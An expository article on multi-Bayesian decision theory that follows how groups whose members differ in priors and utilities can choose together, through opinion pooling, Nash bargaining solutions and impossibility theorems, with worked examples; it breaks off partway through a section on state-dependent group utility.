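# Multi-Bayesian decision theory: how a group of Bayesians with different priors and utilities can choose together

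## The problem as it stood before 1981

Multi-Bayesian decision theory studies how several people should make one decision together when each has their own probabilities for what is true and their own values for the possible outcomes. A hospital board choosing a treatment protocol faces this kind of problem, as does a panel of statisticians who must publish a single estimate. The name comes from the statisticians Samaradasa Weerahandi and James Zidek, who set out the theory in papers of 1981 and 1983. The question is older, and two special cases already had workable answers by then.

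### One Bayesian, then several

A Bayesian has one probability distribution over the possible states of the world and one utility function, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the person values an outcome. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The person's probabilities before seeing the data are called the prior, and those afterward are called the posterior.

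De Waal's 1983 survey in Afrikaans, *’n Oorsig oor statistiese Bayes-beslissingsteorie in die geval van meer as een*, gives the example of a fisherman in the South African town of Knysna who must choose between the lake, which is safe, and the sea, where catches are better if the weather holds. The lake has a utility of 17.3 in good weather and 11.5 in bad, and the sea 20.6 and 4.4. With a prior of 0.548 for good weather, the lake has an expected utility of 0.548 × 17.3 + 0.452 × 11.5 = 14.7 and the sea 13.3, so the fisherman chooses the lake. (De Waal's article prints 13.5 for the lake, an error that doesn't change the choice.) He then hears a forecast of fair weather. Such forecasts precede 41% of good days and 17% of bad ones, so the probability of good weather rises to 0.745. The sea now has an expected utility of 16.5 and the lake 15.8, so he goes to sea.

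Now let $n$ people choose one action that binds them all. Member $i$ has probabilities $p_i(\theta)$ for the states $\theta$ and utilities $u_i(a,\theta)$ for taking action $a$ in state $\theta$, and so values the action at

$$U_i(a)=\sum_\theta p_i(\theta)\,u_i(a,\theta).$$

The list $(U_1(a),\dots,U_n(a))$ is the expected-utility profile of action $a$. In *Multi-Bayesian Estimation Theory*, De Waal, Groenewald and colleagues (1984) call it the "assessment profile" and compute it from posteriors, because their statisticians already have the data.

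De Waal's survey supplies an example. Hennie and Margaret must choose a reception for their daughter's wedding, and their expected utilities are as follows.

| | Open lawn | Lawn with shelter | Town hall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hennie | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Margaret | 2.2 | 3.5 | 1.9 |

They may disagree about the chance of rain, about how much a wet wedding matters, or about both. The profile combines the two kinds of disagreement, and nobody can separate them from the profile alone.

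A decision is Pareto optimal when no other available decision is better for one member and at least as good for all the others. The town hall is not Pareto optimal, because both parents prefer the open lawn. Both lawn options are, because switching from either one to the other makes someone worse off. Two related conditions apply to the group's preferences. The weak Pareto condition requires the group to prefer A to B whenever every member strictly prefers A. The strong condition also requires this when some members strictly prefer A and the rest are indifferent.

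The parents can also toss a coin. In a randomised decision, a chance device with agreed probabilities picks among the actions, and each member's expected utility is the average over those actions. A fair coin between the two lawn options gives Hennie 2.4 and Margaret 2.85, which is as good as the town hall for Hennie and much better for Margaret. A lone Bayesian gains nothing from such a device, because an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers averaged, as Savage (1972) points out in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. But two walkers who disagree about which fork leads home can toss for it, because they agree about the coin. Statisticians generally dislike randomised decisions, as de Waal and colleagues note, but a group whose beliefs or preferences differ enough may have no good alternative.

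### When the members share their utilities

Savage separated differences of taste, which are differences in utility, from differences of judgment, which are differences in probability. A jury is the standard example of a group that differs only in judgment. In legal theory, the law fixes the jurors' values through the court's instructions, so they differ only about the facts. Such a group can act as one Bayesian once it has a single probability distribution, which an opinion pool supplies.

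The linear pool is a weighted average,

$$p(\theta)=w_1p_1(\theta)+\dots+w_np_n(\theta),$$

with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace it to 1961 or even to Laplace. With a common utility function it has a property that matters a good deal later on. The expected utility of an action under the pooled probabilities equals the same weighted average of the members' own expected utilities, so if every member prefers A to B, the pool must too.

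Dietrich and List also report a theorem from papers of 1980 and 1981. Suppose that there are more than two possible worlds, that the group's probability for any event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event, and that the group adopts any opinion all its members share. Then the pool must be linear, with the same weights for every event. A group therefore cannot give its meteorologist more weight on storms and its engineer more weight on bridges, because the resulting numbers might not add up as probabilities must.

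Averaging the members' probabilities causes trouble when evidence arrives, because the result depends on whether the group averages before or after updating. Suppose two people give an event probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, then see evidence that both consider nine times more likely if the event holds than if it does not. If they average first, they start from 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, and the evidence changes the odds to 9 to 4, a probability of 0.692. If they update first, they reach 0.5 and 0.794, which average to 0.647. If the group should act only when the probability is above two-thirds, it will act if it averages first but not if it updates first.

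The gap arises because the person who started at 0.3 gave the evidence a higher probability than the other did, by a ratio of 3.4 to 1.8. Applying Bayes' theorem to the average of their priors is therefore equivalent to averaging their posteriors with weights of 0.65 and 0.35 instead of one half each. De Waal cites the statistician Albert Madansky for the view that the weights of a linear pool need regular revision, and the example shows why, since a group that keeps them fixed does not update as a Bayesian would.

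The geometric pool removes the problem. It multiplies powers of the members' probabilities and rescales the result so that it sums to 1:

$$p(\theta)\propto p_1(\theta)^{w_1}\times\dots\times p_n(\theta)^{w_n}.$$

New evidence multiplies every member's probability for a state by the same factor. Because the weights add up to 1, the weighted geometric mean of those probabilities changes by that factor too, so the group gets the same result whether it pools before or after updating.

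| Equal weights | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pool | 0.692 | 0.647 |
| Geometric pool | 0.663 | 0.663 |

This works only if the members agree about how strongly the evidence speaks for each state. Also, if one member gives a state probability zero, the pooled probability is zero too. Worse, the geometric pool can go against a choice that every member favors. Suppose one member gives three states the probabilities 0.58, 0.02 and 0.40, and another gives them 0.02, 0.58 and 0.40. Both think it 60% likely that one of the first two states holds, and both would take an even-money bet on it. Under the equal-weight geometric pool, that probability is only 35%, so the group would turn the bet down. So even in this easy case, a group with fixed weights has to choose between respecting its members' agreement about what to do and updating consistently.

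Which pool is better depends on what the group wants from it. Dietrich and List defend linear pooling as a fair way to represent the members, but find no good reason to think that it makes proper use of the evidence behind their opinions. For using evidence, they favour the geometric pool when the members share their information, and a related pool that multiplies the probabilities when each member has private information. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, likewise conclude that no single strategy suits every occasion.

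### When the members share their probabilities

The opposite easy case is a group that agrees about the facts and disagrees about what it wants. Here the central result is due to the economist John Harsanyi: Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. In the statement given by Mongin (1994), the theorem assumes that the members and the group all have von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which means that each ranks gambles by expected utility. It also assumes Pareto indifference: if every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant,

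$$u=a_1u_1+\dots+a_nu_n+b.$$

When members share probabilities, they agree on the odds of every action's outcomes. If each member's expected utility is the same for two actions, Pareto indifference requires the group to value them equally. The group's value for an action therefore depends only on the members' expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two actions, each member's expected utility is halfway between those of the two actions. The group also ranks gambles by expected utility, so its value is halfway too. With a biased coin, both the members' expected utilities and the group's value are the corresponding weighted averages. A function that preserves these averages for all mixtures must be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities plus a constant. Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights, but adding the strong Pareto condition lets the group choose weights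 that are all positive.

The theorem does not determine the size of the weights. Suppose that Hennie and Margaret agree about the weather. With equal weights, the sheltered lawn beats the open lawn by 5.5 to 5.0, but with double weight for Hennie, the open lawn wins by 7.8 to 7.5. Restating Hennie's utilities in a unit half as large has the same effect as doubling her weight, although nothing about Hennie has changed. Choosing the weights therefore requires a comparison between one person's utility and another's, which the theorem does not provide.

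Harsanyi used the result as an argument for utilitarianism. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* presents the standard objection that a total of utility numbers has no particular moral significance unless the numbers are connected to well-being. This objection matters less to a committee that only wants to reach a decision than to a moral philosopher, but the committee still has to agree on the weights.

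### When they share neither

When members differ in both probabilities and utilities, the two recipes no longer work together. The group can still maximise a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities, and with positive weights the result will be Pareto optimal. But each member's probabilities are multiplied by that member's own utilities, and a sum of such products does not in general split into one group probability times one group utility. If the group instead pools the probabilities, adds up the utilities and combines the two, it can end up choosing something that every member opposes. Proofs published between 1979 and 1998 would show that a single Bayesian viewpoint can respect unanimity only in limited cases.

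Savage had already proposed a rule for groups in 1954 that does without a single viewpoint altogether. The group in Savage's model is of the easier kind, with one utility function and different probabilities, but the rule uses only the expected-utility profile, and so it makes sense to ask whether it would work more widely. For each member, take the expected utility of the action which that member thinks best and subtract the expected utility of the action under discussion. The difference is the member's regret. (Savage preferred the word "loss" and found "regret" too emotional.) The group minimax rule then tells the group to make the largest regret of any member as small as possible:

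$$\min_a\ \max_i\ \Big[\max_{a'}U_i(a')-U_i(a)\Big].$$

The rule allows randomised decisions. If Hennie and Margaret had the same utility function and disagreed only about the weather, under the rule they would choose the open lawn with probability 0.38 and the sheltered lawn otherwise. Each parent's regret would then be about 0.5.

The rule is most attractive when evidence is easy to get. Savage imagines Peter and Paul, who must place a joint bet on which side has won a large vote. Peter is certain that 55% voted for the proposal, and Paul is certain that 55% voted against it. Without further evidence, the best they can do is toss a coin, which gives each a regret of 0.5 on a prize of one unit. If they may inspect 1,001 random ballots, they can agree beforehand to bet on whichever side has the majority in the sample. Each is sure that the sample will support his view, and the regret falls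 to about 0.0008.

Savage acknowledged the rule's weaknesses. The ballots make the contract acceptable to Peter and Paul but don't make them agree, and one of them will want to break it once they have seen the sample. This is a serious problem when someone applies the rule on behalf of a group that never made a contract. Members also have a motive to lie about their probabilities. Savage called the rule "flagrantly undemocratic" because an opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or fifty do, and suggested that minimising the average regret might be more democratic. When members share a utility function, this is equivalent to using the linear pool with equal weights, because each member's best attainable value is a constant and doesn't affect the comparison.

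The statistician Herman Chernoff also objected that adding an option can change how minimax regret ranks the others. Suppose two committee members are choosing a banquet, without using coin tosses to decide. Chicken is worth 5 to the first and 4 to the second, and duck is worth 3 and 5. The largest regret is 1 for chicken and 2 for duck, so they choose chicken. Then they learn that goose is available, worth 0 to the first and 8 to the second. The largest regret is now 4 for chicken and 3 for duck, both felt by the second member, and 5 for goose, felt by the first. The committee therefore switches from chicken to duck.

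Savage agreed that this would be absurd in one person, and imagined a customer who tells the butcher, "Seeing that you have geese, I'll take a duck". His theory of individual choice begins by requiring a person to rank all acts in a single order. For a committee, though, Savage thought the switch "would not be strange". The rule finds a compromise, which nobody had claimed was the best act, and new options can reasonably change what counts as a compromise. This argument seems right, if limited, and is an early departure from the idea that a rational group must behave like a rational individual.

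The rule still does not work when members differ in taste as well as judgment, because it compares one member's regrets with another's, and regrets are differences in utility. If Hennie and Margaret have separate utility functions, restating Hennie's in a unit half as large raises the probability of the open lawn from 0.38 to 0.55, even though neither parent's wishes have changed. Such a group needs either an agreed way to compare its members' utilities or a rule that does not require comparing them, such as the bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950.

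## 1981 to 1986: Weerahandi and Zidek apply Nash bargaining to statistical decisions

Nash devised his bargaining solution for two people. In *Multi-Bayesian statistical decision theory* (1981), Weerahandi and Zidek applied it to statisticians who must act together although their priors and utilities differ. They developed the theory further in *Elements of multi-Bayesian decision theory* (1983).

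### How the rule works

Each member starts from their own posterior and their own utility function, and works out the expected utility $U_i(\delta)$ of every available decision $\delta$, including the randomised ones. The member then subtracts the disagreement point $c_i$, the utility of reaching no agreement. De Waal and colleagues, whose 1984 report appeared in a journal in 1986, describe $c_i$ as what the member's current assets are worth to that member. Anyone can veto a decision that leaves them below $c_i$, so the group considers only decisions that leave nobody worse off than that. Among these it chooses the one with the largest Nash product,

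$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big[U_i(\delta)-c_i\big]^{\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0,\quad \alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_n=1.$$

The exponents are the members' bargaining weights, which are both one half in Nash's own version with two members. The rule multiplies gains in utility, unlike geometric pooling, which multiplies probabilities. It produces a decision without producing a group prior or a group utility function, so the impossibility proofs about single Bayesian viewpoints do not rule it out.

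De Waal applies the rule to the wedding reception. No agreement means no reception, which is worth 0 to each parent, and Hennie has a weight of 0.6 and Margaret 0.4. If they choose the open lawn with probability $d$ and the sheltered lawn otherwise, the Nash product is

$$(2.0+0.8d)^{0.6}\,(3.5-1.3d)^{0.4}.$$

Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

$$\frac{0.6\times 0.8}{2.0+0.8d}=\frac{0.4\times 1.3}{3.5-1.3d},$$

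and so $d=0.615$. Hennie's expected utility is then 2.49 and Margaret's 2.70. The Nash product is 2.573, against 2.54 for the open lawn alone and 2.50 for the sheltered lawn alone. The town hall, which is not Pareto optimal, plays no part. Restating Hennie's utilities in a unit half as large would multiply every product by the same number, $2^{0.6}$, and the probability would still be 0.615. Savage's minimax rule lacks this property.

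The rule assumes that the members disclose their preferences completely and honestly. De Waal and colleagues exclude bluffing and changeable threats, and assume nothing else about how the bargaining goes. If Hennie falsely claimed that having no reception was worth 1, the calculation would select the open lawn for certain, and Hennie would get 2.8 instead of 2.49. So the rule describes a reasonable settlement among honest people but does not predict the outcome of a real negotiation. In *Generalized Nash products for bargaining games with incomplete information* (1991), Weerahandi and Zidek later considered bargainers who lack full information about one another.

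### Why a product?

Nash listed conditions that a solution should meet and proved that only the product meets them. De Waal regards two of these conditions as beyond criticism: the solution must be available to the group and must be Pareto optimal. He considers three others open to dispute.

- Invariance: multiplying one member's gains by a positive constant changes nothing except the number that records that member's gain.
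- Symmetry: if the set of available gains stays the same when the members trade places, they gain equally.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the group would choose a decision from a large set, it still chooses that decision after some of the others have gone.

De Waal illustrates the last condition with two people who value money equally and have 100 rand to share. They take 50 each. If someone then forbids the second person to take more than 60, they still take 50 each, because the limit only removes divisions they had not chosen.

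The proof for two people starts with the available point that has the largest product of gains, using units in which each person's gain there is 1. No available pair of gains can then add up to more than 2, because a randomised decision that gave such a pair a small probability, and (1, 1) the rest, would have a product above 1. All the available pairs therefore lie in the triangle of non-negative gains that add up to 2 or less. If the whole triangle were available, symmetry and Pareto optimality would require the solution (1, 1). Removing the unavailable points leaves (1, 1) in the set, so by independence it is still the solution. By invariance, the same point is the solution in the original units. The argument needs randomised decisions because without them the group might be unable to mix two points.

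De Waal reports that the economist Ehud Kalai dropped the symmetry condition and found that the remaining conditions lead to the same product, but with exponents (the bargaining weights) that may be unequal. Two people with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would split the 100 rand 60 to 40. A member's bargaining weight is thus the share they would receive of a prize that everyone values in proportion to its size.

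### Objections and rival solutions

Because of invariance, Nash's solution makes no use of a common scale even when the members have one. If two people must divide 60 chips, and a chip is worth 1 rand to one of them and 2 rand to the other, Nash's solution with equal weights gives them 30 chips each, worth 30 rand to one and 60 to the other. De Waal thinks that two people who value a rand equally would in practice split the chips 40 and 20, so that each ended up with 40 rand. Kalai therefore replaced invariance with a weaker condition, under which the solution need only stay the same when everybody's utilities are multiplied by the same factor. This leads to a proportional solution, in which the members' gains are in a fixed ratio and are as large as the options allow.

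De Waal and colleagues defend Nash's solution by arguing that there is no satisfactory general way to compare different people's utilities. This argument is good when the members are weighing a rainy wedding against a dull one, but weaker when the stakes are sums of money and the members have similar means. A group in the second case may well prefer Kalai's solution.

Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky raised a different objection, about independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose two people can have gains of (0, 1), (1, 0) or (0.75, 0.75), or any mixture of these. With equal weights, the Nash solution is (0.75, 0.75). If (1, 0.7) replaces the last option, the two people can still match or improve on every pair of gains they could reach before. Yet the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), so the second person's gain falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

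Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with a condition that rules this out. In their solution, each member gets the same fraction of the largest gain that the member could have had, and that fraction is as large as possible. The two people then get 0.75 each before the change and 0.77 each after it. But this solution has an oddity of its own. When the second person may take no more than 60 of the 100 rand, the division changes from 50 each to 62.5 for the first person and 37.5 for the second, although neither had wanted the divisions that the limit removed. (De Waal prints these two shares in the reverse order.)

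For the reception, the competing solutions give quite different chances of an open lawn.

| Solution | Probability of open lawn | Hennie | Margaret | Weight for Hennie that gives the same Nash solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash, equal weights | 0.10 | 2.08 | 3.38 | 0.50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.43 | 2.35 | 2.93 | 0.57 |
| Nash, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.62 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 0.60 |
| Kalai, equal gains | 0.71 | 2.57 | 2.57 | 0.62 |

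All four are Pareto optimal, so the Pareto condition doesn't rule any of them out. De Waal observes that a suitable choice of weights in the Nash product reproduces the rival solutions, and the last column gives the weights that do so here. He also calls the choice of weights an open question. This is a serious gap, because the answer can be very sensitive to the weights. The parents always choose the sheltered lawn if Hennie's weight is below 0.48, and always choose the open one if it is above 0.67. Unlike the units of utility, the weights can at least be set by votes, seniority or financial stake, without comparing how much different people care.

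Nash's solution also stays the same if a member leaves with a guarantee of the gain already agreed. In a group of three, the departing member's factor in the product becomes a constant, so the other two have no reason to change the decision. A weighted sum of utilities has the same property, but it lacks the Nash solution's invariance to rescaling a member's utility.

De Waal and colleagues use the strong formal similarities between the group's problem and Abraham Wald's theory of statistical decisions. Wald judged a statistical procedure by how well it performs in each possible state of the world. In their version, members take the place of states. A Pareto optimal decision then corresponds to what Wald called an admissible procedure, which means that no other procedure does at least as well in every state and better in some. The weights in a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities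 correspond to a prior over the states. Much of Wald's mathematics carries over, but the analogy is imperfect because the members' utilities, unlike Wald's performance figures, are not all on one scale.

### When estimators need a coin toss

The rule is awkward for statisticians because it can require random estimates. Van Eeden and Zidek (2005), in *Multi-Agent Predictors of an Exponential Interevent Time*, call having to resort to them "practically objectionable", so it is useful to know when a group can do without them.

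De Waal gives a case in which it can. Two inspectors must estimate the proportion of a factory's ball bearings that are defective, and each assigns an estimate a utility of 1 minus its squared error. One would choose 0.12 and the other 0.26. With equal weights, the Nash product is largest at 0.1898, close to the midpoint. A coin toss would not help, because the penalty grows so fast with the error that each inspector prefers a moderate error for sure to an even chance of a large one.

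The opposite can happen when a bad miss does nearly as much harm as a worse one. Suppose the members are estimating the mean $\theta$ of a normal distribution, and the utility of an estimate $d$ is

$$u(d,\theta)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-\theta)^2}{2W}\right).$$

A perfect estimate has a utility of 1, and a very bad one has a utility near 0. A small $W$ represents strong preferences, since only an estimate close to the truth is then worth much. If member $i$ has a normal posterior with mean $m_i$ and variance $E$, averaging the utility over that posterior gives

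$$U_i(d)=\sqrt{\frac{W}{V}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-m_i)^2}{2V}\right),\qquad V=W+E.$$

Each member's expected utility is therefore a bell curve centred on that member's own posterior mean.

Take two members, and measure from the midpoint between their posterior means, so that these are $-h$ and $h$. As the estimate $d$ moves from $-h$ to $h$, the pair $(U_1,U_2)$ traces a curve. A coin toss between two estimates gives a point on the straight line between their positions on the curve. Fixed estimates are therefore enough exactly when the curve bulges outward all the way along, so that no such line passes outside it. The slope of the curve is

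$$\frac{dU_2}{dU_1}=-\frac{h-d}{h+d}\,e^{2hd/V}.$$

For an outward bulge, the slope must get flatter as $d$ increases, because $U_1$ is then falling and $U_2$ is approaching its maximum. The logarithm of the slope's size has the derivative

$$\frac{2h}{V}-\frac{2h}{h^2-d^2},$$

which must not be positive anywhere between $-h$ and $h$. That requires $h^2-d^2\le V$ throughout. The condition is hardest to meet at the midpoint, where $d=0$ and it becomes $h^2\le V$. Since the posterior means are $2h$ apart, fixed estimates suffice exactly when

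$$|m_1-m_2|\le 2\sqrt{W+E}.$$

De Waal and colleagues extended the two-person result to larger groups, where the relevant distance is between the highest and lowest posterior means.

The limit follows from the shape of a bell curve with variance $V$, which bends downward within $\sqrt V$ of its peak and upward farther out. While the means are within $2\sqrt V$ of each other, the midpoint is on the downward-bending part of both curves, and a compromise there is better than a gamble. Hager and Durrant-Whyte (2013), in *Information and Multi-Sensor Coordination*, use this idea to decide when a robot should merge the readings of two sensors and when it should keep them separate because one may be wrong. Their test gives the same limit of $2\sqrt V$ when the variances are equal, but when they are unequal it is too lenient as a test of whether a coin toss would help. The exact limit then lies between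 2 and 2.6 times the square root of the smaller variance, so one demanding member can make randomisation worthwhile even if the other is easily satisfied.

When the two members' favourite estimates are $4\sqrt V$ apart, the midpoint gives each member only 0.14 of the maximum, which is the utility they expect from their own favourite. A fair coin toss between the two favourites gives each about 0.50. Just beyond the limit, the difference is much smaller, and the members would do better to toss between two estimates, each partway from one favourite to the midpoint.

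Bargaining weights can also affect whether the group randomizes its choice. De Waal and colleagues give an example in which two statisticians estimate a pair of means, and one's expected utility falls more sharply with distance than the other's. With both disagreement points at zero, the Nash solution is randomized only if that statistician's weight is between about 0.06 and 0.65. Outside that range, one side has enough weight to make the solution a fixed estimate.

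More data usually restores consensus because it draws the posterior means together. The permitted distance between them also shrinks, because $E$ falls, but it never drops below $2\sqrt W$. Suppose two members have priors with variance 1 and means 10 apart, and they share observations with variance 1. After $n$ observations, their posterior means are $10/(n+1)$ apart and $E=1/(n+1)$. They need four observations before a fixed estimate suffices if $W=1$, and twenty if $W=0.01$.

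De Waal and colleagues conclude that strong preferences can be overcome only with large samples, and that $E$ eventually hardly matters because it approaches zero. The example supports the first point, except that these two members never need more than 24 observations, however small $W$ is, because the gap between their means shrinks faster than $\sqrt E$. Larger groups tend to need more data because their most extreme members start farther apart.

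Van Eeden and Zidek found a case that allows more disagreement. Their two Bayesians estimate the average waiting time between events and judge an estimate by its ratio to the true value. They can use a fixed estimate, without a coin toss, whenever the higher of their two preferred estimates is no more than $3+\sqrt 8$, or about 5.8, times the lower. With little data, the permitted ratio is even larger. Their priors have the same shape and differ only in scale. If the scales are within a factor of $3+\sqrt 8$ of each other, the two never need a coin toss, whatever the data. Van Eeden and Zidek left the problem open for three or more people.

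These conditions all apply when the group already has the data. De Waal and colleagues note that a group choosing a plan before the data arrive would have to average each member's expected utility over the possible data sets, and that their theorems would then fail. The timing can also change the decision. Savage's Peter and Paul are certain of opposite results in a vote. If not betting is worth 0 to both and their weights are equal, then before they inspect a sample of the ballots, the Nash product is highest for a plan to bet on the side with the majority in the sample, and each is almost sure of winning. Afterward neither has changed his mind, but the product is now highest for a coin toss. A lone Bayesian who makes the best plan in advance has no such reason to abandon it when the data come in.

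## 1979 to 1998: proofs that no single Bayesian viewpoint respects unanimity

Nash's rule gives a group a decision but no probabilities or utilities of its own. A group that had them could use them for every new question, update its probabilities on evidence and keep to its plans. Between 1979 and 1998, economists and statisticians proved that such a group viewpoint can almost never respect all the members' unanimous preferences unless it copies one member.

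### Merging beliefs and values separately

The obvious way to build a group viewpoint is to merge the members' probabilities with one formula and their utilities with another. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, examined every procedure of this kind that meets three conditions.

- The group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities, and its utilities only on the members' utilities.
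- If all the members have the same probabilities, the group adopts them.
- When the group maximises expected utility with the merged probabilities and utilities, its decision is always Pareto optimal.

They proved that only a dictatorial procedure for beliefs, in which one member's probabilities become the group's whatever the others think, can satisfy all three conditions. The linear and geometric pools therefore both fail to meet them, however the group merges its utilities.

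The first condition is the easiest to question. A committee might merge beliefs and values together, so that the weight of a member's opinion about rain depends on how much that member minds getting wet. The theorem doesn't cover such methods. It also concerns only procedures fixed in advance to handle any opinions the members might hold, so it leaves open whether two particular people could find a compromise.

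### Dick and Jane

Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish closed both gaps in *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision-Makers* (1989). Their theorem applies to any two Bayesians who differ in both probabilities and utilities but agree on the ranking of at least one pair of lotteries (gambles with known odds), which excludes people whose tastes are exactly opposed. For two such people, the only Bayesian viewpoints that satisfy the weak Pareto condition are the autocratic ones, which copy one member's probabilities and utilities, and no Bayesian viewpoint satisfies the strong condition. The result holds however the group arrives at its viewpoint, but it assumes state-independent utility, meaning that an outcome has the same value in whatever state the person receives it.

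Their example has two people, Dick and Jane, one uncertain event $E$ and three prizes. Both give the worst prize a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. Dick gives $E$ a probability of 0.1 and the middle prize, $r$, a utility of 0.1. Jane gives $E$ a probability of 0.3 and $r$ a utility of 0.4. They have a choice between two acts.

- Act $f$ gives a 0.8 chance of $r$ if $E$ happens and a 0.04 chance of the best prize if it doesn't.
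- Act $g$ gives a 0.21 chance of the best prize if $E$ happens and a 0.2 chance of $r$ if it doesn't.

Any remaining probability goes to the worst prize. Dick values $f$ at 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.044. The table gives the other values and those of a group that averages the two probabilities and the two utilities.

| Viewpoint | $f$ if $E$ | $g$ if $E$ | $f$ if not | $g$ if not | $f$ overall | $g$ overall |
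| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dick (0.1, 0.1) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.044 | 0.039 |
| Jane (0.3, 0.4) | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| Average (0.2, 0.25) | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.072 | 0.082 |

Dick and Jane both prefer $f$, but the averaged viewpoint prefers $g$. In fact it considers $g$ better whether $E$ happens or not.

Dick and Jane agree for opposite reasons. Dick likes $f$ for what it offers if $E$ doesn't happen, which he thinks very likely. Jane likes it because she values $r$, and $f$ gives her a good chance of $r$ if $E$ happens. The averaged viewpoint assigns a lower probability than Dick does to $E$ not happening, and a lower utility than Jane does to $r$, so neither reason is strong enough to favor $f$. Later authors asked whether a group should respect this kind of agreement.

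A different group utility would not help. If the group gives $E$ a probability of 0.2, it prefers $g$ by 0.01 whatever utility it assigns to $r$.

### Why only the two members remain

Each possible viewpoint can be plotted as a point, with the probability $p$ of $E$ on the horizontal axis and the utility $u$ of $r$ on the vertical axis. The first step of the proof shows that any acceptable compromise lies in a box. Dick and Jane both prefer any chance above 0.3 of getting the best prize to getting it only if $E$ happens, so the group's $p$ cannot exceed 0.3. Similar comparisons show that $p$ is at least 0.1 and that $u$ lies between 0.1 and 0.4. Dick is at the lower left corner of the box and Jane is at the upper right.

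The second step uses a hyperbola. For someone with the viewpoint $(p,u)$, the value of $f$ minus the value of $g$ is

$$(p-0.2)(u-0.25)-0.01.$$

The viewpoints that make this zero form a hyperbola centred on the middle of the box. Dick is beyond its lower left branch and Jane is beyond its upper right branch, so both prefer $f$. Everyone between the branches prefers $g$.

Adjusting the acts moves the branches. If $f$ offers a chance of $0.05-k$ of the best prize instead of 0.04, and $g$ offers $0.2+k$ instead of 0.21, the difference becomes

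$$(p-0.2)(u-0.25)-k.$$

The product is 0.015 for both Dick and Jane, so they prefer $f$ whenever $k$ is smaller than that. Within the box, $p$ is never more than 0.1 from the centre and $u$ never more than 0.15, so the product reaches 0.015 only at Dick's and Jane's corners and is smaller everywhere else. For any other viewpoint in the box, a $k$ between its product and 0.015 gives a pair of acts on which that viewpoint contradicts both Dick and Jane. If the person with the higher probability had the lower utility, the two would occupy the other corners, and the same argument would work with a mirror-image hyperbola.

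Even a small concession by Jane can make the group violate unanimity. Suppose the group adopts Jane's probabilities and utilities, except that it lowers the probability of $E$ from 0.3 to 0.28. The product is 0.012, so take $k=0.013$. Dick and Jane each prefer $f$ to $g$ by 0.002, but the group prefers $g$ to $f$ by 0.001.

A group that copies one member's preferences satisfies the weak condition, because it prefers whatever that member prefers. But it fails the strong condition. Dick is indifferent between having $r$ for certain and a 0.1 chance of the best prize, while Jane prefers $r$. The strong condition therefore requires the group to prefer $r$, but a group that copies Dick is indifferent. Copying Jane fails in the same way, because she is indifferent between $r$ and a 0.4 chance of the best prize, while Dick prefers the 0.4 chance.

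The theorem shows that a conflict exists, but not that it is large. In this example, if Dick and Jane follow the averaged viewpoint in a choice between two acts, they lose at most 0.03 each on average, on a scale where the worst prize is 0 and the best is 1. The bound is half the product of their differences, 0.2 in probability and 0.3 in utility. So if the members nearly agree about either the facts or the prizes, an averaged viewpoint might be good enough in practice, even though it isn't strictly Paretian.

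### Larger groups and Savage's axioms

With three people, a compromise is sometimes possible. Suppose Sally joins, with probability 0.5 for $E$ and utility 0.1 for $r$. The three members' average probability is then 0.3 and their average utility is 0.2. The average of their products of probability and utility is (0.01 + 0.12 + 0.05)/3 = 0.06, which equals the product of the averages, 0.3 × 0.2. The averaged viewpoint therefore values every act at the average of the members' values, so it respects all their unanimous preferences, even under the strong condition. But this equality is a coincidence. If Sally's probability were 0.4, equal weights would no longer work, and with more events and prizes many such equations would have to hold at once.

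In a 1995 paper, Philippe Mongin studied groups of any size using the axioms of Savage's theory of individual choice. *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* (Mongin 1998) summarizes the results. Weak conditions, such as Pareto indifference or the weak Pareto condition, lead to a dictator. The strong Pareto condition leads to a contradiction unless the members have identical probabilities or identical utilities. Both conclusions depend on technical assumptions, and Mongin notes that unexpected possibilities appear when these are relaxed. The example of Dick, Jane and Sally shows why some such assumption is needed.

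The name of the paradox comes from Mongin's example of an insurer who wants to sell a new kind of policy and consults a panel of experts. The insurer doesn't know how to elicit probabilities, so the experts rank the possible versions of the policy. It seems reasonable for the insurer to follow the panel whenever it is unanimous, and also to be as consistent as each expert is. Mongin points out that some writers gave up the first requirement and others gave up the second. He tried to keep both by loosening the definition of a Bayesian.

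### Letting the group's utility depend on the state

A group can respect unanimity by maximising a fixed weighted sum of its members' expected utilities. If Dick and Jane have equal weights, this sum is 0.084 for $f$ and 0.079 for $g$, so the group chooses $f$. But the 1989 theorem shows that the group cannot have a single probability for $E$ and a single utility for $r$.

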